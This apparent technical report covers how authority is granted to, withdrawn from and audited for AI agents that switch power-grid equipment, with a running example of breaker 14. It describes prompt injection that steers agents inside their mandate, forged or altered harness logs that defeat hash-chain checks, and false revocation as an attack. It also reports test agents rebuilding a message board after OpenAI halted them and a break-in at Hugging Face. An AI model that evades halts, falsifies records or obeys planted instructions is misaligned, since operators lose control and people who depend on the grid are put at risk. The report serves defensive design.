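Approving several commands at once creates a similar problem. In one of Santos-Grueiro's cases, all five models grouped two changes that a person had approved together, and the first change invalidated the approval for the second. The unprotected software made the second change anyway in all five runs. An engineer who approves opening breakers 14 and 15 together could cause the same problem, so the gateway should check the second command against the state of the grid after the first.

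### A gateway for old controllers

Many controllers can't check authority themselves. According to CISA guidance from February 2026, quoted by MeriTalk, secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades, but many operators still use the old ones. Replacing every controller would be slow and expensive, so a gateway can check authority for them.

*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) gives the example of an old controller that accepts Modbus commands from anyone. One rule determines who can reach the controller. A second rule, applied by a proxy in front of the controller, determines which commands may pass, because even a supplier with legitimate access might try to change a setting. The proxy closes the connection if it receives a message it can't read. For the distributor, the gateway would verify the agent's signed request and then send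 the controller a plain "open" command it understands.

The controller still obeys anyone who gets round the gateway. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* notes that this kind of "wrapping" doesn't protect communications beyond the gateway's coverage. Someone using a forgotten maintenance modem or a laptop plugged in at the substation could open breaker 14 without any mandate. The attacker at the Polish heat plant got in by a side route of this kind. Rafy and Santos-Grueiro's formal guarantees assume that every command passes through the check.

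The distributor therefore has to close the other routes. The agent should have no password for the controller and no network path to it except through the gateway. The last stretch of cable should run inside a locked cabinet, and maintenance ports should stay disconnected until someone needs them. The distributor can also compare breaker movements with the gateway's approvals. A movement with no approval, protective trip or recorded manual operation to explain it suggests that someone has found another way in.

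### Milliseconds and seconds

When a tree falls on a line, a protection relay must detect the surge in current and trip the breaker before equipment burns. *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems* (2023) cites industry guidelines that allow 1 to 2 milliseconds for this response, including all network and processing delays. Other work uses a limit of 3 milliseconds.

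Digital signatures can be too slow for checking authority before an action takes effect. *Authentication of Smart Grid Communications using Quantum Key Distribution* (2021) found that RSA, a common signature method, took 160 milliseconds to sign and verify a short message with a large key. An authentication code made with a shared secret key took less than 2 milliseconds. The international standard for substation messages used to recommend RSA signatures but switched to shared-key codes in 2020, according to *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026).

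To use such a code, the sender combines the message with the secret key and attaches the result, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the two results. Every device in the group has the same key, and *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (2025) points out that any of them can therefore forge messages from the others. An AI agent should never hold that key, because the code shows only that a message came from somewhere in the group, not which device sent it or who authorised it.

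Planned switching, such as the job on breaker 14, can wait a second or two for a full check.

| Action | Time available | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| A relay trips a breaker during a fault | 1 to 3 milliseconds | A shared-key code at most, and no mandate |
| An agent opens a breaker for planned work | Seconds | Signatures, the full mandate chain, current readings and single use |
| An agent proposes something outside its mandate | Minutes or longer | The same, plus a person's approval |

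### Where an interlock must decide

An interlock is a simple, independent safeguard that responds to a physical condition, whoever is giving the orders. It might shut down a boiler when its pressure gets too high or prevent a switch from closing onto an earthed line. An interlock should act without waiting for permission, because if a relay needed a valid mandate to trip a breaker, an expired certificate could prevent the trip and lead to a fire. It should also block dangerous commands, even those with valid credentials.

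In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated chemical plant that AI agents could adjust in response to faults, but the agents couldn't bypass its 11 independent safety functions. The plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios when no agent intervened. With three of the four language models tested, agents whose actions went through a validation step reduced that to five to eight scenarios.

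For the fourth and smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the results depended on the kind of check. Without any validation, 13 scenarios ended in a stop. Fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure reduced this to seven, but having a language model judge the actions instead raised it to 15. In four scenarios in which the plant lost cooling, the researchers found no single permitted action that would have kept it running, so the right outcome was for the safety system to stop the plant, whatever the agent proposed.

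### A misled agent that stays within its mandate

Suppose a water company lets an agent set the chlorine dose anywhere between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre. After heavy rain the water is dirty and needs a dose near the top of that range. A hidden instruction in a supplier's report tells the agent to save chemicals, so it chooses 0.5. The gateway lets the request through because the agent is genuine, its mandate covers the dose, and the request is fresh.

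Cryptography can't catch this, because every statement in the request is true. Surapani and colleagues argue that the decision point should consider where the instruction came from as well as who holds the permission. This would help if the agent's software kept a reliable record of what the agent had read. But the agent may have read fifty documents before choosing a dose, and it can be hard to tell which one influenced the choice.

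Checking an action's physical consequences catches some of these cases. In Xia's tests with Claude models, a planted note led agents to approve unsafe requests. The gate blocked nearly all of these requests because they would have broken a voltage limit. Rafy acknowledges that this kind of check can't determine whether the operator's aim is legitimate, so an agent could still black out a street for no reason if the grid as a whole stayed within its limits. The water company's best protection is probably to make the permitted dose depend on a separate measurement of how dirty the water is.

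### Human approval and two-person rules

A person who knows it has been raining might question the low dose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for high-stakes actions. They add that designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made that choice could skip it.

In *Provable Authority*, the approver signs the digest of the exact transaction. If anyone later changes the bank account in the transaction, the digest changes and the approval no longer applies. The approver must also have their own authority for that transaction, and approving it doesn't widen the agent's standing permission. For breaker 14, the engineer would sign the digest of the switching command, not a message that reads "Agent requests permission to continue".

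Human approval works only if the screen shows everything that matters. Several of the advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected describe products that hid part of a command from the person approving it, so the software ran something the person had not approved.

Approval out of habit is harder to fix. NIST warns about reflexive approvals, and Rafy mentions automation bias, in which repeated suggestions lead people to trust a machine too readily. Neither gives figures, and none of the designs described here reports how many bad commands human approvers catch. The distributor could measure this by occasionally slipping a harmless but wrong request into the queue during training.

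A two-person rule adds a second approver. Suppose each approver misses one bad command in ten. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same command only one time in a hundred. But if both look at the same screen and the mistakes come from what it shows, they will tend to miss the same commands, and the combined rate will stay close to one in ten. Xia cites old experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than expected by chance. Two AI agents used as approvers would probably have the same weakness, especially if both run on the same model. Blackburn and colleagues also list collusion among the risks their protocol doesn't remove.

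A second approver is most useful when they know something the first doesn't. Reclosing breaker 14 after the repair is the most dangerous step of the job. The engineer can see the state of the network from the control room, but only the crew leader can count the crew and confirm that everyone is clear. The gateway should require both signatures before it lets any agent close the breaker, and the crew's padlock should keep the breaker open until the crew has left.

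## How authority is withdrawn from a running agent

At 14:00 the engineer calls off the job on breaker 14, but the switching agent is still running and its mandate lasts until 15:00. A gateway that has not been notified would accept the mandate for another hour. The distributor can shorten that period either by issuing mandates that expire within minutes unless someone renews them, or by sending a revocation notice to every gateway that might accept the existing mandate.

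### Short expiry and revocation notices

When authority expires after a short time, the engineer can withdraw it by not renewing it, and no message has to reach the gateway. The first link's expiry time also limits the whole delegation chain, because no link may outlast the one before it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a related design that ties a sub-agent's credential to regular signed proof that its parent is still running. When the proofs stop, the sub-agent's authority soon ends.

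Short-lived mandates must be renewed constantly, so if the server that renews them fails, every legitimate agent stops within minutes. South notes that long tasks can outlast their first token, so an agent needs a way to get new ones, and the distributor must be able to withdraw that ability as well.

A notice can take effect within about a second and lets a mandate last as long as the job. But it has to arrive, and somebody has to know which gateways need it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) compared ten simplified models of these methods on 1,000 simulated gateways. The results below come from runs in which an operator withheld notices from a fifth of the gateways.

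| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Credentials expire after 60 seconds | No evidence afterwards of which gateways had stopped accepting them |
| The gateway asks a status server before every call and refuses if it gets no answer | 600 messages per gateway, and a 20% loss of availability for legitimate work |
| The gateway reads a signed log every 10 seconds | About 51 calls per gateway accepted after withdrawal, for 6 messages |
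| The issuer pushes notices, with a separate route to repair missed ones | About 0.9 calls per gateway accepted after withdrawal, for 8 messages |

When the operator withheld half the notices, the last method needed 9.5 messages per gateway, exceeding the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set beforehand. Fifty unwanted commands would matter far more to a distributor than one or two extra messages. The distributor could probably also check a status server for every switching command, because a substation gateway handles few of them, though the lost availability would worry it more than the traffic.

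### How many actions can follow a withdrawal

As long as the gateways are connected, an agent that makes *r* actions per second can complete at most

r × (d + s + q)

actions after withdrawal. Here *d* is the delay in seconds until the gateways learn of the withdrawal or the credential expires, *s* is the clock error that could make a gateway accept an expired credential for longer, and *q* is the time for which queued work may still run. The three add up because, in the worst case, the agent works at full speed through each of them in turn.

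Suppose an agent adjusts the output of rooftop solar panels, sending two commands a second.

| Arrangement | d | s | q | Most actions after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandates expire after five minutes | 300 | 2 | 30 | 664 |
| A notice reaches the gateways within one second | 1 | 2 | 30 | 66 |
| The same, and the gateway rechecks queued commands before releasing them | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

In the second row, the queue accounts for 60 of the 66 actions, so a faster notice would barely help. Clock error is easier to remove. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design for supercomputers in which each machine uses its own timer to track how long its authority lasts. The machine starts timing when it asks for renewal and subtracts a safety margin from the allowed period. If the margin is large enough, clock errors end the authority early instead of extending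 it.

The value of *d* should be measured on a busy day. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) allowed 0.4 seconds for a stop command to reach each site, based on pilot runs, but in the main runs the slowest 1% of commands to the busiest site took about 2.3 seconds or longer. The rate *r* must also include everything the agent has started, so ten sub-agents working at the same speed would multiply the bound by ten.

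A cap on the number of uses changes the bound. If the credential has *n* uses left, the most actions that can follow withdrawal is the smaller of

n and r × (d + s + q).

With 20 uses left, the solar agent could send at most 20 commands in the first two arrangements and only 6 in the third. Working faster would use up the credential sooner without allowing more commands. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated an agent making 100 calls per time step. A 60-step expiry allowed 6,000 calls after withdrawal, and a notice that took five steps to arrive allowed 500. A cap of 50 uses allowed 50, because the agent then had to ask the issuer for a new credential and was refused. The extra checks added 2 to 10% overhead.

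Parakhin's cap applies to each credential separately. If the solar agent gave five sub-agents credentials with 20 uses each, they could send 100 commands in total unless all five drew on one shared count. A cap also doesn't limit the harm each action can do. The mandate for breaker 14 allows only one use, but even that may be harmful if the crew has changed its plans.

### Stopping the agent without stopping its work

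Cancelling an agent's run may not stop its actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested cancellation on six widely used agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its tasks. In every one, Khan found a set-up in which an action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Typically the tool was running in a separate thread that the framework couldn't interrupt. Timeouts had similar faults in several frameworks, although the OpenAI Agents SDK didn't allow its own timeout to be attached to a tool that it couldn't stop.

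The tests used small programs with no model or physical equipment, so they show that the fault exists but not how often it matters. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that blocks any action from a cancelled run. As long as every action had to pass through it, the gate stopped every violation in the tests, and it added about a millisecond per write.

Authority can also persist after the agent that first used it is gone. In the OpenAI test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to be isolated used shared credentials, which they legitimately held, to create a message board. Zhan and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the storage behind the board. Within two days, newly started agents had built another, on which roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

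Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a successful stop can mislead.

| What the operator sees | What may still be active |
|---|---|
| The task service acknowledges the cancellation | Work already under way or handed to another agent |
| The agent's process has exited | Timers, queued jobs and credentials it created elsewhere |
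| The issuer has revoked the first token | Credentials derived from that token, and jobs that a service has already accepted |

They propose a stronger test, which they call root-scoped quiescence. The "root" is the original grant, here the engineer's. The authority has ended only when nothing that depends on that grant can cause a new effect. Applied to the distributor, the procedure would be:

1. A central ledger retires the grant, and from then on nobody can issue or extend authority under it.
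2. Each gateway installs a fence, a lasting rule that rejects any later command relying on the retired grant.
3. A coordinator accounts for every job, credential and message created under the grant, including messages in transit. Two systems can both truthfully report empty queues while a command is travelling between them.
4. The coordinator reports that the authority has ended, that something is still live, or that the evidence is insufficient. It never treats a timeout as success.

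Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 prepared cases. In the two most informative cases, a separate worker process scheduled an action before the stop and attempted it afterwards. Cancellation alone let the action through in both cases, and retiring the grant without a fence also let it through. With the grant retired and a fence in place, the protected service rejected the action, even after a restart. The other cases included missing evidence, which the prototype correctly did not count as a successful stop.

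The whole test ran on local software, with harmless records standing in for real effects, so it supports the logic of the design more than its practicality. A distributor would also need every system that can hold a job to report on that job, and an old work-order system may be unable to. The procedure does not cover physical motion, so a fence will not stop a valve motor that has already begun to turn.

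### When a revocation is complete

A revocation has to reach every gateway, and a delivery receipt doesn't prove that it has. Liu, Yu and Zhang divide revocation into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a notice, receives the recipient's acknowledgement, and learns that the recipient has stored the notice. Then the gateways start refusing calls, and finally the unwanted effects stop. Many systems could report success at the third or fourth stage, before the gateways start refusing calls.

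Their main test used 16 cloud machines, including eight gateways in front of file and database services. Two receivers accepted revocation notices, and each passed them on to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the link between the second receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each notice, but 112 of the 225 test calls took effect after the revocation. This happened in all 30 rounds and again on a second set of machines. Once the researchers restored the link, no calls got through.

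The proportion was about half because the test blocked half the gateways, so it is not an estimate of how often revocations fail. But the test shows how a control room could display "revoked" while half its substations still accepted the agent's commands.

Liu and colleagues also gave a live AI agent ten file and database tasks and revoked its authority after its first call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls over 20 runs, and all of them failed. When the revocation got stuck, the agent made 344 further calls and changed files or databases 145 times. The agent was poor at the tasks, completing only 4 of 60 attempts.

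For breaker 14, the distributor should therefore wait for a signed receipt from each gateway that can reach the breaker, and then check that the breaker hasn't moved. This assumes the distributor has a complete list of those gateways. A notice that cannot be delivered needs different treatment, because no receipt will come.

### Agents with more than one source of authority

Suppose a contractor runs an agent that calculates power flows for both the distributor and the company that owns the high-voltage grid. If the distributor withdraws the authority it granted, shutting the agent down would also stop its work for the grid company. But if the agent has passed some of the distributor's work to another firm's agent, revoking authority only on the contractor's systems would not reach that second agent.

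Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, address both problems by revoking a single link in the delegation graph, the map of who has authorised whom. If G is the graph, e is the withdrawn link and reach(G) is the set of agents that can trace valid authority back to a trusted starting point, the agents that should lose authority are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}).

An agent loses its authority when a withdrawal leaves it with no valid path. The contractor's agent would keep its authority from the grid company, but the other firm's agent would lose its authority if it depended entirely on the distributor.

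The researchers recorded 500 runs of office-style workflows in the LangGraph framework and replayed 1,960 withdrawals of authority. Cancelling everything below the withdrawn link gave the right result in 35.7% of cases. This method wrongly shut down the agent in all 320 cases where an agent had a second source of authority. Cancelling only within one organisation was right in 49% of cases, and it missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed an organisational boundary. VERA's own rule was right every time because the researchers used that rule to define the right result.

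If the distributor and the grid company withdraw their grants at the same time, a system that checks each withdrawal separately will find both times that the agent still has the other grant, and will wrongly leave it running. In randomly generated graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent that should have been stopped in about 21% of the combinations tested. It would do the most harm in an emergency, when several parties revoke grants together.

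VERA assumes that any one grant is enough. It would give the wrong result for a job that needs approval from both the engineer and the crew leader, where the authority should end if either withdraws approval. An agent that keeps running under the grid company's grant must also not use that grant to finish the job the distributor cancelled. Zhu and Wang handle this by requiring a fresh decision that the other grant covers exactly the same operation. VERA only works out who should lose authority. The gateway tests examined the separate problem of notifying them.

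### Agents acting on bad information

Revoking an agent doesn't correct false information it has already given to other agents, and those agents can still act on it with valid authority. If the planning agent wrongly reported that the hospital's second supply was live, the switching agent could still rely on that report after the planning agent was revoked.

Zhan and colleagues built Airlock for this situation. It records which agent read which output, so when an alert arrives it can trace the bad information forward and block only the actions that depend on it. In one test, an assistant controlled a lamp using a schedule with a planted error. By the time an alert arrived, 15 of 81 tasks had already used the bad schedule. Blocking the schedule at its source still let 13 more wrong lamp commands through. Shutting down the assistant's whole team prevented them but ended the service. Airlock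 also blocked all 13 and left an unrelated automation agent working normally.

In tests with real lamps and agents running on several models, Airlock also stopped every wrong command after an alert. These tests are closer to operational technology than most of the evidence on revocation, although lighting the wrong lamp harms nobody. But the system struggled with 63 simulated sites on two computers, and a distributor may have hundreds of substations. Its central record fell up to 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided wrong actions after the alert.

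### Stopping halfway through a switching sequence

A faster stop is not always better for physical equipment, although everything so far has treated it that way. Suppose the repair needs a longer sequence, in which the agent first moves some customers to a neighbouring line, and the engineer withdraws the agent's authority partway through.

| Last step completed | State of the network | Probable best next step |
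|---|---|---|
| Close switch 20, joining the two lines | The lines run in parallel, so a fault on one may trip both | Reopen switch 20 |
| Open switch 13, separating the customers from the section under repair | The neighbouring line supplies the customers, but the section is still live through breaker 14 | Wait, and keep the crew away |
| Open breaker 14 | The section is dead | Wait, and close nothing until the crew leader confirms that everyone is clear |

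Stopping is reasonable after the second or third step but not after the first, which leaves the network worse off than before the job began. The distributor could treat the first two steps as a unit. The gateway would let the agent close switch 20 only if the agent's authority would last long enough to open switch 13 as well, and the plan would include the command to undo the first step if the second can't go ahead.

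A withdrawal would then consist of a halt, which stops the agent from starting anything new, and a supervised return, which brings the equipment to a safe state. The return has a separate mandate that the engineer signed before the job and that covers only a few commands, such as reopening switch 20. The suspect agent should not hold that mandate, because whatever misled it may still be misleading it. A person or a simple program could carry out the return instead.

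Several existing designs contain parts of this arrangement. Airlock distinguishes holds, which an operator can lift, from permanent revocations. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, also separates suspension from revocation. A suspended participant must have its identity and the scope of its authority confirmed again before it resumes, and the system does not automatically resubmit requests it rejected during the suspension. Automatic resubmission could be dangerous in switching, because a command that was safe when first sent may no longer be safe twenty minutes later.

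When an agent fails, *HearthNet* (2026), a smart-home system, sorts the agent's unfinished jobs into confirmed, in-flight and blocked. Another agent can take over an in-flight job only with fresh authorisation based on the current state of the home. Otherwise the job goes into a queue for another attempt or to a person for review. A control room should probably leave out the automatic retry and send every unfinished switching step to the engineer. None of these designs defines a safe state for a power network. The distributor's engineers would have to define one for each job, as they already do when people operate the switches.

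### Who may halt, return and revoke

A halt should be easy to trigger. Any control-room operator should be able to halt an agent, and so should the crew leader, who may be the first to notice a problem. Automatic monitors also need this power, because an agent can do a lot in the time a person takes to read an alert. Blycha and colleagues cite NVIDIA's statement that its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its boundary. A halt must not block the return commands, manual switching or the relays that trip breakers during faults.

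The return involves new commands to live equipment, so the engineer in charge should order it. Any step that could energise the section under repair should also need the crew leader's agreement, as reclosing breaker 14 does. Lifting a halt deserves similar care.

Whoever granted the authority should be able to revoke it permanently. VERA accepts a revocation only if the organisation that created the link has signed it. The distributor's security team would need the same right, in case an attacker has stolen the engineer's key.

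A contract can settle who is responsible for commands that get through after an agent's authority is revoked but before the gateways block it. Blycha and colleagues propose a legal design in which revoking an agent's authority also voids every credential derived from it, and the revocation document determines the legal position of anything the agent does afterwards. This helps to assign blame, but the gateways still have to stop the commands.

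### False revocation as an attack

Anyone who can withdraw an agent's authority can also disrupt services that rely on that agent. If an electricity distributor uses agents to restore supply after a storm, an attacker could prolong the blackout by getting their authority revoked.

Signatures stop attackers from forging revocations. In VERA's tests, the software rejected all 500 revocations from parties that had no right to issue them. But an attacker may be able to get a legitimate agent revoked without forging anything. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested a defence that plants fake credentials as bait and revokes any agent that uses one. The defence caught three attacking agents on their first use of the bait, 39 to 59 seconds after they had received it, and denied their next 58 requests. In another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key in its instructions found the bait, used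 it instead, and lost its access.

That agent made the mistake unprompted, but an attacker could try to cause it by hiding an instruction in a work order that tells the switching agent to use the "backup" key. The defence would then revoke a genuine agent. If it also revoked everything below that agent in the delegation chain, one hidden instruction could disable a whole group of agents. The attacker could also flood or block a status server. Gateways that refuse commands when the server doesn't answer would then turn away legitimate agents.

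The distributor can limit the damage by matching the response to the evidence. A single automatic alert would justify a halt on one agent. Permanent revocation, or a halt on many agents at once, would need a person to confirm it, and staff would keep a way of switching by hand that doesn't depend on the agents' credentials. The halt should come before anyone reviews the alert, because a solar agent sending two commands a second could send another 120 while someone spent a minute deciding whether the alert was genuine.

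## How records show who authorised an action

Suppose a hospital loses power at 13:20, moments after breaker 14 opens. By the time an investigator arrives, the mandate has expired and the agent is doing other work. The investigator has to establish what the engineer asked for, what the mandate allowed, who approved the command, why the gateway let it through, what the gateway sent and what the breaker did. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design for audit evidence, also lists messages between agents, work tickets and snapshots of the system's state. The gateway may have relied on a reading that wrongly showed the hospital's other supply as live, and without a snapshot the investigator couldn't tell whether the meter or the gateway was faulty.

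### A record for breaker 14

In a hash-linked log, every entry contains a hash of the entry before it. Whoever writes an entry signs its content together with that hash:

entry(i) = content(i), H(entry(i−1)), signature over both

H is the hash function, and the first entry uses an agreed starting value. The log for the breaker job might contain six entries.

| Entry | Time | Content | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
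| 1. Instruction | 09:40 | Make the line dead for the insulator job | Engineer |
| 2. Mandate | 09:45 | Open breaker 14 once, between 13:00 and 15:00 | Engineer |
| 3. Approval | 13:19:50 | The digest of the exact command | Engineer |
| 4. Decision | 13:20:02 | "Allow", with the agent's signed request and the readings used | Decision point |
| 5. Command | 13:20:03 | "Open", sent to the controller of breaker 14 | Gateway |
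| 6. Effect | 13:20:04 | Breaker open, no current on the line | A separate meter |

Suppose someone tries to blame the engineer by changing entry 2 to cover breaker 15 as well. Her signature no longer matches the text, and the hash in entry 3 no longer matches entry 2. To hide the change, the culprit would have to re-sign entries 2 to 6, which takes four parties' keys. If a single log server signed everything, its one key would be enough. As a remedy, *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents from a separate machine, proposes giving the latest hash to an outside party, because a rewritten log would no longer produce that hash.

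| Tampering | Does the log reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 2 or removes entry 3 | Yes, because the later hashes no longer match |
| Someone cuts off entries 5 and 6 | Only if an outsider holds a later hash |
| The log's operator shows two investigators different versions | Only if they compare their latest hashes |
| The gateway sends a second command and never records it | No |
| A thief signs a mandate with the engineer's stolen key | No |

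In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026) warns about the cut-off log and the two versions, and recommends submitting hashes to an independently monitored log.

A stolen key does less harm if the log adds its own time to each entry. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes using that time, instead of the signer's, to decide whether a signature was made before the key was withdrawn. If the engineer reports the theft at 15:30, a mandate that reaches the log at 16:00 is void even if the thief dated it 12:00. But a mandate that the thief logged at 14:00 would still look genuine.

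### Events that nobody wrote down

An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that runs the model and calls tools for it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider can check such a log. They added a hash chain to a coding harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times, because it shows only that nobody changed the record after the harness wrote it.

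Careful reading didn't reliably reveal altered records. Researchers changed one place in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to spot the changes. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the genuine ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records.

A second log, kept by a separate process, worked much better. It recorded the messages between harness and model, the programs that started and the files that changed. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had dropped some of the model's tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs, a fault that nobody had planted. The second log took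 up 2.78 times as much storage as the records it checked.

In the hardest test, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result. The message log therefore showed a pass too, but the log of programs had recorded the failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a software test had failed. At the substation, entry 6 provides this independent check. If the gateway reported its own success, it could record an opening that never happened, through a fault or deliberate falsification. The researchers tested only coding agents, on tasks of at most seven minutes, but none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

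Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proved that better cryptography can't fill this gap. Suppose the distributor claims that its agent had a valid mandate for every breaker it opened in March. In one possible history, the agent opened ten breakers with mandates and logged all ten. In another, it also opened an eleventh without a mandate and left that one out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so no method that reads only that log can confirm the claim. Confirming the claim requires a record that the agent doesn't write and that would show any extra opening.

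Disproving the claim takes less evidence than proving it. One recorded opening is enough if the register of mandates is complete and contains no mandate for that opening. If a disk failure has destroyed the part of the register that could have held such a mandate, the right verdict is "undecided", because the mandate may have existed.

Zhao also distinguishes a click from a grant of authority. In an invented example, an agent emails a file to an outside address after its chat window records that a user confirmed the email. The company's policy requires permission from a separate server, which has none on file, so the email breaks the policy. So for breaker 14, a note from the agent that "the engineer clicked yes" should not count as entry 3.

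### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents in isolated areas "with no write access to logs". They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and recording the chain of grants whenever an agent passes on authority. At the distributor, the gateway and the meter would send their entries to a log server where the agent has no account. Those copies would have survived the reset that erased the controllers' logs at the second Polish heat plant. A substation that loses its link would have to keep its own log and merge it with the server's later.

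The distributor's own administrators could still alter the server. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that when an operator controls an append-only log, others must still trust the operator. The distributor could send the latest hash to the company that runs the high-voltage grid every few minutes. It could then no longer rewrite older entries unnoticed, and the hash would reveal nothing about the switching.

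The Australian guidance also warns that agents' long chains of reasoning produce very large and repetitive logs. In *aiAuthZ*, the operator can erase an entry's encrypted contents after a set time but keep its place in the chain of log entries, so the remaining entries can still be verified.

### Why a secure connection is not proof

Non-repudiation means that a party can't credibly deny having sent or authorised something. Suppose a contractor's agent connects to the distributor's gateway over mutual TLS. The gateway's log contains a request to open breaker 14, but the contractor denies sending it.

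After the signatures that open the connection, the agent and the gateway work out a set of shared secret keys, which they use to encrypt each message and attach a code that exposes any change. The gateway can be confident that a request came from the agent, because only the two of them have the keys and the gateway didn't write the request itself. But the code doesn't prove this to a court, because the gateway could have invented the request and produced a valid code for it. The opening signature shows, at most, that someone with the agent's private key opened a connection, not what they sent.

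The Australian guidance recommends mutual TLS for calls between agents and services "to ensure non-repudiation", but mutual TLS does not ensure this. The guidance also calls for cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, which do provide the necessary evidence. Only the contractor's agent should have the key that signs its commands, so the gateway can keep a signed command and show anyone that the agent issued it. The distributor should use both methods, because mutual TLS still keeps out strangers and eavesdroppers.

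The receipts in *aiAuthZ* are QR codes that people can forward or photograph, and 94% remained readable after such handling. But as with TLS messages, anyone who can check a receipt could also forge one, because each contains an authentication code that is made and checked with the same secret key.

### Signed receipts

In February, Booth and colleagues at NIST asked the public how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to link actions to human authorisation. Several later proposals rely on signed receipts.

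In Nelson's scheme, the user signs a receipt containing a list of permitted and forbidden operations, a time window and a hash of the instructions the operator gave the agent. A public log must accept the receipt before the agent starts. If the operator later changes the instructions, the hash no longer matches and the system must refuse the action. *Permit Receipts for Permit-Before-Commit Authorization of AI-Agent and Workload External Effects* (Lee, 2026) proposes a receipt that a system checks before it commits an action with outside effects. Both proposals are individual Internet-Drafts that expire in December 2026.

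Figuera's receipt is issued after the action and signed by the service that received the request. It contains hashes of the request and the result, encrypted so that only the agent's owner can read them, and it is added to a public log. On a laptop with a simulated log, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. A receipt is 467 bytes and can be sent after the breaker has moved, so even a slow substation line could carry it.

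The agent's signed command shows the distributor's investigators what the contractor asked for, and the gateway's signed receipt shows the contractor what the distributor did in response. A public log suits a power network less well, because the unencrypted part of each receipt identifies the service that signed it, so an attacker could learn when each gateway is active.

Figuera acknowledges that a log operator could return ten valid receipts and withhold ten others. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, and no services have adopted the scheme yet.

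### From a record to a responsible person

Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone's key signed a document from proof that the person understood and intended the particular effect. Signatures can reliably prove that the key was used, but proving understanding and intent remains an open problem, and they argue that more cryptography can't solve it. Nelson gives the example of a user who lets an agent write to a calendar without meaning to let it delete every event.

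Knowing what someone intended to authorise doesn't settle who is to blame for the result. Suppose the engineer approved opening breaker 14 because a faulty meter showed the hospital's other supply as live. Her signature proves that she authorised the command, but the fault might lie with the people who maintained the meter, the supplier of the gateway, or managers who gave her thirty approvals to review in an hour. The record helps to test each explanation, but a court or regulator has to decide which duties each party had.

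Blycha and colleagues call the distance between technical permission and legal liability the "legal attribution gap". They cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also argue that an agent's unpredictability doesn't excuse the organisation using it, because unpredictable behaviour is now a foreseeable risk. Developers may face claims too. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over incidents that included the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The Australian guidance advises organisations to assign legal accountability for their agents in advance. For the distributor, that means naming the person accountable for the agent before it can operate a breaker.

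### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. As Zhao explains, Article 12 requires that such systems be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, so whether the duties apply to an agent depends on its use. It is unclear whether an agent that does routine switching would count as a safety component. Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would prove that a person authorised an action, so a distributor could comply and still be unable to answer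 the investigator's questions.

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, commanders and operators who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. These duties apply to people and don't define what a digital record of authorisation should contain.

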